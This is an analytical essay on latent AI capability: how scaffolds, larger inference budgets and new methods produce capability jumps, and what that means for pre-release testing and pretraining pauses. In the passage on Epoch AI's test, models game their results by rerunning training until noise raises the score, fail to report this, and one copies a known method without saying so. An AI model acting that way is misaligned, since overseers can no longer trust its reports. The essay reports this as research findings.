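METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several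 actions and other copies rate them.

To allow for chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product was clearly better or worse. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. The comparison may put the products at a slight disadvantage, because companies design them for use with a person checking the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

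Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models under different scaffolds. In the best cases, a scaffold designed for the test matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for price and differences between tests, scaffold choice explained more of the variation in accuracy than model choice did.

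The two results are compatible. METR compared good scaffolds with other good scaffolds on programming tasks, and gave each model a generous budget. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, even to search the web. They warn that a different baseline would have given different results and that specialised scaffolds may work only on the tests they were built for. A poor scaffold can therefore leave much of a model's ability unused, but once a developer has a decent one, the best known alternatives may add little. This suggests that well-resourced programmers have less to gain from better scaffolds than people in fields where nobody has built a good one.

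The benefit also depends on the model. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model matters, but critics of their position argue that it limits what any scaffold can achieve, since the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier. If the critics are right, some systems gains require a better base model, which fits the renewal view.

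### What larger budgets add

Several measurements from 2026 show that tests with the usual budgets understate what recent models can do. In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than cybersecurity tests usually allow.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, then tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model could use millions of tokens per attempt, replace old parts of its working notes with a summary when they grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, a program told the model whether each answer was right. These are the average gains from raising the usual budget to the new one:

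| Test | Tokens per attempt | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
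| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small, but the usual budgets there were already large and the increases were less than twofold, so programming agents may still benefit from more tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, even 600 times more tokens barely improved the results.

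All the scores count a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model got no feedback. In ordinary use, a model has to choose one answer. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the tests, so part of the measured capability depends on a perfect checker, as with pass@k.

In cybersecurity, the effect of a larger token budget is easier to express as months of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at that rate. The guess in the main reply in the 2025 debate, that very large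 inference budgets might be worth 6 to 12 months, was only slightly low for cyber tasks.

The gap has also widened. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a developer who kept testing at the smaller budget would miss more capability with each generation. This partly supports the objection that elicitation can fail gradually, but testers can find and correct this failure by raising the budget. The objection is most worrying for failures that no known method would reveal.

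Longer tasks also take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from true inference scaling, in which a model uses extra computation to do something it otherwise couldn't. A person given 20 times as many hours can finish a task 20 times as long without becoming more skilled. AISI found that agents' token use also rises roughly in proportion to how long a task takes people. That relationship alone would make the horizon about 20 times longer with 20 times as many tokens, but the actual increase was sevenfold. The 13 months may therefore come largely from tasks that the smaller budget cut short. They still count as latent capability at the larger budget, but they are little evidence of whether models can convert extra thinking into greater skill.

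Large budgets helped much less on a different kind of task. METR (2026) gave agents more than $10,000 to spend on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time to about 86 seconds. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then looked for the budget at which hiring people becomes the better choice.

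For the six runs, that budget was between nothing and $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training time, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real ones. Even with $3,000, the agent and a person would each have improved the program by only about 1.2%. The agents' inefficient experiments accounted for most of the cost in most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the maximum speedup. So in this contest, most of the spending beyond the first few thousand dollars achieved little, even though a program could check every result.

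### Reasoning past the length used in training

Reinforcement learning can bring out only the skills that help at the computation budgets it uses. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving once they reach the most computation they used per task in training from models that keep improving at much larger budgets. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

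One unusually large training task shouldn't set the limit, so Tillman defines N as the level such that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict:

$$S(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

S(C) is the score measured with compute C, and f is the curve fitted to the scores below N. A slope of 1 means the model improves as fast as before, and a slope of 0 means it has stopped improving.

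A hypothetical model used up to 100,000 tokens per task in training. Below that length, each tenfold increase in tokens added 10 points to its score.

| Tokens per task | Score on the earlier trend | Measured score | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 million | 60% | 55% | 0.5 |
| 2 million | 63% | 56.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 70% | 56.5% | 0.33 |

The model improves at half the earlier rate up to 2 million tokens, then stops improving. Its ceiling is 20 times N. Without compute extrapolation, its score would have stayed at 50%.

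Tillman puts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that stop at the training length, and thinks developers began to get past it only within the last year, perhaps only in some fields. R1-Zero's results are consistent with this, since its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length during training. A proper test would have given the earlier version the longer limit without training it further.

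McFadyen and colleagues' results also fit Tillman's timeline. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. But the developers may have trained the later models on longer tasks, which would raise N without any extrapolation. Only the developers know how much computation their training tasks used. The strongest hint of extrapolation comes from MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not. It seems unlikely that many of the model's training tasks were that large.

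If compute extrapolation is real, it limits the main reply's argument. Reinforcement learning may have brought out most of what a model can do with 100,000 tokens while leaving unused a lot of capability that appears only with 10 million. Tillman expects better management of long contexts and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. Those improvements could add to an existing base model's unused capability without new pretraining.

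### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Unless OpenAI's training included many tasks of that size, the agents were working far beyond N. A test with a standard budget would almost certainly not have revealed what they could do together.

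The run shows how much a large system can achieve, but it provides little evidence about the base model. The success could have come from a better base model, heavier post-training, the software that coordinated the agents, or the number of agents. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to run an older model with the same software and budget, and run the same model with smaller budgets. Credit for the underlying method is also in dispute, which makes it harder to tell how much of the idea came from the agents.

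Redwood Research's distinction applies here too. A very hard proof may need a lot of work from anyone, so the size of the budget alone doesn't show that extra computation made the agents more capable. A single success also doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have had nearly the same chance or almost none. A curve of the probability of success against compute would be more informative. OpenAI reported this relationship for another mathematical result, the Erdős unit-distance problem.

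The problem also suited this approach unusually well because a computer could check the finished proof. Thousands of agents can try different routes, and any number can fail as long as the system can identify a route that works.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Without a checker to identify correct answers, extra attempts soon stop helping. Brown and colleagues, quoted in METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' abilities, found that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as the number of samples grew 10,000-fold. But when a majority vote or a second model had to choose the answer, performance levelled off after several hundred samples.

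In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The gap has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for whether unused capability is running out. Models may already be able to do open-ended work well, in which case better grading would let reinforcement learning bring out that ability. Or they may lack the ability and need to be taught it. The bound from the 2025 debate assumes the first explanation throughout, so it gets looser as the gap grows.

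In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, letting the model submit more answers helped more when it learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The difference is probably smaller there because a programming agent can run its own code and find many mistakes without being told.

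HealthBench is the closest of the five tests to open-ended work because it grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. Using more tokens hardly helped. When models could submit several answers without feedback and the best one counted, the share of runs that reached a fixed standard rose by 12.7 percentage points, with nearly all of the gain coming within three submissions. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one because they couldn't reliably tell which was better.

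The 12.7-point gain is probably too high an estimate of latent capability. A small language model graded the answers imperfectly, so picking the highest-graded of several answers favors those graded too generously as well as those that are medically better. Some of the gain may still be achievable, because in a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost performance on some of the tests.

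## What the answer implies for sudden jumps

If post-training is using up latent capability, a new method has less to bring out all at once, so sudden jumps should get smaller. This suggests that improving AI sooner could make its later progress safer.

### The case for improving agents early

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) made this argument about agents built from language models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped start ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. It had to decide how much to publish about what agents could do, knowing that developers might use the results to build better agents.

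Christiano compared neglected agents to "dry tinder". In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, a small extra investment could raise performance sharply. Companies would make that investment as soon as agents looked profitable, and developers would then find the easy improvements quickly. If developers found these improvements earlier, fewer would be left to find at that point.

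Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. Powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful a day is later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems and governments take them more seriously. If c is the share of the day that comes back and v is the value of a later day compared with one now,

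$$\text{net value} = c\,v - 1$$

For technical safety work, Christiano put v at about 2, and in many cases much higher. With v = 2, the net value is zero when c = 0.5, which fits Christiano's description of the sign as ambiguous. The net value is +0.8 when c = 0.9 and −1 when c = 0.

The value of c depends on how neglected an area is. Speeding up every kind of progress by one day brings everything forward by exactly one day, so c must average zero over all areas. Christiano expects c to be positive for software and well below zero for computing hardware. Agents were a favourable case for the argument in 2023. By late 2026, some developers may be spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, so the argument is weaker for programming agents. It probably still holds in fields where nobody has built a good scaffold.

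### Objections to the argument

Christiano accepts that early improvement speeds up progress overall. Better agents attract investment in AI generally, and he would strongly discourage anyone from improving them just to make AI safer. Improving agents early to avoid sudden jumps later also assumes that the early improvement is not itself dangerous. Readers of the 2023 post objected that people who work on agents now will be better at building them around stronger models later. Their work would then reduce the unused capability of current models but help developers exploit that of later models faster. Christiano had heard a similar argument about momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it, but he admitted that the question was not straightforward.

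A different objection is that new methods can reach capability nobody had counted. In the 2023 discussion, one participant guessed that training agents from start to finish with reinforcement learning would make at most a marginal difference, while another expected a big one. OpenAI's o1 appeared the next year, and reinforcement learning on long reasoning turned out to be very powerful. A developer who had tried every scaffold known in 2023 would still have missed the capability this method reached.

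Progress can also be dangerously fast without any sudden jump. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. These views are compatible with the 2023 argument, which was about how much progress could come at once.

### A simple model of supply and use

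The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let P be the size of the pool for the whole field, in months of progress at a fixed reference rate. New base models add a months of latent progress a year. Routine post-training and scaffold building extract a share of whatever is in the pool, at a yearly rate r:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = a - rP$$

Because r is a continuous rate, it can be greater than 1. If no new base models arrived, routine work would extract 63% of the pool in a year at r = 1 and 95% at r = 3. Developers extract more than new base models add when the pool is large and less when it is small, so the pool settles at P = a/r, where the two amounts are equal. Now suppose an unlock releases half of the pool at once.

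| Months added a year (a) | Extraction rate (r) | Settled pool | Jump from an unlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 3 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 24 | 3 | 8 months | 4 months |

Tripling the extraction rate cuts the jump from 6 months to 2, as the depletion view predicts. If base models then add latent capability twice as fast, the jump doubles to 4 months, as the renewal view predicts, but this is still less than the original 6. Jumps shrink whenever extraction speeds up by a larger factor than the supply of latent capability. So evidence that each new base model brings more latent capability doesn't by itself show that the risk of large jumps is growing.

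Latent capability goes unused for an average of 1/r years, which is 12 months at r = 1 and 4 months at r = 3. Nobody seems to have measured r, but this delay suggests a way to estimate it. Most of the methods that developers have adopted since 2022 took a year or two to become routine, which suggests an r of 1 or less. But developers now apply known recipes to a new base model before they release it, which suggests a much higher r.

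In the model, depletion can also look like acceleration while it is happening. Suppose r rises suddenly from 1 to 3 while a stays at 12. In the first year, the pool falls from 12 months to 4.4, and developers achieve 19.6 months of visible progress instead of 12. In the second year, they achieve 12.4. Someone who watched only test scores would see a burst of progress and then a slowdown, although the base models had improved at the same rate throughout. Some of the rapid progress since the first reasoning models may be such a burst.

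### Which assumptions matter

In the last row of the table, visible progress runs at 24 reference months a year, twice as fast as in the other rows. A jump of 4 reference months therefore equals only 2 months of progress at the recent pace. Measured this way, the jump depends only on r, so it is no bigger than in the second row. But for someone worried about a fixed level of dangerous capability, the relevant measure is the 4 reference months.

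Another important assumption is that routine work extracts a fixed share of the pool. If skilled staff or computing power limited developers to 10 months of extraction a year while new base models added 12, the pool would grow by 2 months every year and never level off. If developers could extract 14, the pool would eventually run out.

The most doubtful assumption is that an unlock draws on the same capability as routine work. Suppose routine methods can reach 9 of the 12 months added each year, and the other 3 stay hidden. After three years, the hidden part is 9 months. Raising r from 1 to 3 cuts the reachable part from 9 months to 3 but leaves the hidden part unchanged. A new method that released half of the hidden part would cause a jump of 4.5 months in either case. Heavy post-training would then be falsely reassuring, because it uses up only the capability that developers already know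 how to reach.

A new method can also enlarge the pool, because the pool's size depends on which methods we count. In the second row of the table, the pool settles at 4 months. If a discovery adds 10 months to what existing base models could reach, the pool grows to 14 months. If developers then quickly bring out half of that, the jump is 7 months, larger than any in the table. Routine work shrinks the pool back to about 4 months within a year, unless later base models also add more capability of the new kind.

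Reasoning training may have worked like this. Its estimated gain equaled about 20 months of growth in training compute, though the range is very wide. That is more than the whole pool in any row of the table. Either the pool in 2024 was much bigger than in these examples, or reasoning training reached capability that a careful measurement in 2023 would have left out. A small measured pool is therefore weak evidence against a sudden jump from a method of this kind.

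Compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving at compute budgets far above those used in its training, could be the next such method. Tillman expects that in many cases the improvement will have no absolute limit, or will stop only at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the training budget. High limits are more likely where a model can easily recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity.

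### Jumps on release day and jumps afterwards

New base models arrive one at a time, not in the steady stream used in the equation. Suppose one arrives each year and adds 12 months of latent progress, and the extraction rate is 3. The pool then holds 12.6 months on the day a model arrives and 0.6 just before the next one. The average is still 4 months, but an unlock that releases half of the pool would cause a jump of 6.3 months on the first day and 0.3 on the last.

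A developer can draw out much of a base model's unused capability before release, and the public then sees the gain as a jump on release day. Claude Mythos Preview, which is about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, may be an example. Heavier post-training can therefore make release-day jumps bigger and later jumps smaller.

The kind of jump matters a lot for safety. When a new model is far better than the last, its developer can test it first and limit who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a new method can improve models that are already in use, and the first person to know about it may not work for the developer. Goemans and colleagues point out that a scaffold can spread freely once people know how to build it, and that groups with few resources have built advanced ones.

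Many safety policies rely on tests before release. A developer compares the model's abilities with a danger threshold and adds safeguards if they are too close to it. The test is useful only if the distance to the threshold is larger than the improvement that later methods will add to those abilities.

Suppose a model tests 5 months short of the threshold and its own pool is 12 months. No new base model will refill this pool, but routine work at r = 1 still brings out 7.6 months of progress in the first year, so the model crosses the threshold without any unlock. If its pool is only 4 months, known methods can never take it that far. Heavy post-training before release is useful here because the test result is then close to the most the model can do with known methods. A discovery that added 10 months to the pool could still take the model over the threshold.

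A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test the model again, add safeguards or withdraw it. None of this works for published weights, because people keep their copies. Hermes 4, for example, appeared about a year after Meta published the weights it was built on. It was trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but a danger threshold is about what people can eventually do with the weights, whether later training elicits an ability or teaches it.

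Jumps in older open models can also be dangerous without moving the frontier. If an open model is 8 months behind the best closed one and a new scaffold adds the equivalent of 5 months of progress, the open model still trails, but many more people can now use the capabilities it gained. Goemans and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who say the base model still limits what a scaffold can achieve.

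Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers retest released models whenever someone finds a new way to improve them. Developers could watch code-sharing sites, social media and public rankings of agents for these methods. They could also try to forecast how much unused capability remains. Forecasting looks most promising for gains from extra inference compute, which follow fairly regular curves, and less promising for gains from scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues accept that safety decisions can't yet rely much on forecasts.

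Cloud companies could also look for unusual spikes in inference compute, since some dangerous uses of a model may need a lot of it. But Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such use would stand out from ordinary heavy use, and monitoring customers raises legal and privacy problems. Monitoring would also miss anyone who runs published weights on their own hardware.

### Pausing pretraining while other work continues

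Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

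In the illustrative model, a pause in pretraining sets a to zero while r continues. The table shows the effect of a field-wide pause over six weeks, starting from the settled pool of 4 months with a = 12 and r = 3.

| | Visible progress in six weeks | Pool afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 1.4 months | 4.0 months |
| Pretraining stops | 1.2 months | 2.8 months |
| Pretraining stops and r rises to 4 | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |

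A short pause in pretraining hardly slows visible progress, because developers still have a pool of unused capability to draw on. If they move the spare computing power to post-training and r rises to 4, visible progress speeds up slightly. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training them. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham pause.

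The real effect would also come later than the table shows, because a base model whose training was delayed from November to January would have reached users only months after training began. Other developers have not paused either.

A longer pause would make more difference. After a year without new base models, developers starting from the same pool would have made 3.8 months of progress instead of 12, leaving only 0.2 months for a method that draws on that pool. So a long pause in pretraining reduces the risk of a sudden jump in existing models, but it may increase the risk of one when pretraining resumes. If the computing power available for training kept growing fourfold a year, the first run after a year's pause could use four times as much as the run it replaced, and progress that would have come in several releases might come in one.

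The AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models of AI development, estimated how long Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, assuming that other research and development continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

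In the equation, the missing base-model progress is lost for good, so the delay eventually sets progress back by the full six weeks. The AI Futures estimate implies that developers recover nearly all of that time. That seems plausible for a single delay, because researchers can use the delay to improve the training recipe and then start a better run. But the estimate comes from a forecasting model of the whole research process, and nobody has tested it against a real pause.

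Anthropic's other new measure, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found a delay of 37 days for superintelligence. The total exceeds 14 days because the wait applies to one model after another, but it is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

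Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development altogether and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In the equation, this stops both extraction and supply, so the pool stays the size it was when the pause began. Participating companies would stop looking for unlocks, but anyone outside the agreement who had an existing model's weights could continue. This pause would therefore leave more room for a jump in existing models than a pause in pretraining alone, although fewer people would be trying to cause one.

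### Whether AI could find unlocks faster

AI could change the size and frequency of jumps by doing the research itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI published its first test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

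GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after a similar amount of training time, counting only gains within the task's scope. On a more generous reading it achieved 35%, but it made training much slower. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. A developer using such agents to search for unlocks would have to check every claimed discovery, which would use up much of the time saved.

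Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match its result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So even when the models had the right idea, they struggled to make it work.

This is fairly good evidence that the best models available in mid-2026 could not reliably find new post-training methods on their own. It is weaker evidence about unlocks, because Epoch AI has so far used only one human method for comparison, and 3,000 GPU hours is tiny by a large developer's standards. SDPO is also probably a much smaller advance than reasoning training was. Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving, and expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. They plan to repeat the test with other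 methods.

AI is already useful for more routine parts of the work. Owen and Bye cite evidence that it can write research software, create datasets and improve a program against a fixed measure. These uses help developers bring out capability by known methods. In the illustrative model, they raise r, which speeds up progress for a while but leaves less unused capability for an unlock to release.

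If AI becomes good at inventing methods, unlocks should become more frequent and individually smaller. With a = 12 and r = 1, yearly unlocks that each release half of the pool cause jumps of about 4.6 months. If they come every three months, each jump is only about 2.2 months, because the pool has less time to refill. If unlocks were frequent enough, the jumps would merge into a faster trend. This might not happen if some discoveries enlarge the pool, as reasoning training may have done, or if a developer keeps several discoveries secret, so that outsiders see their combined effect in a single release.
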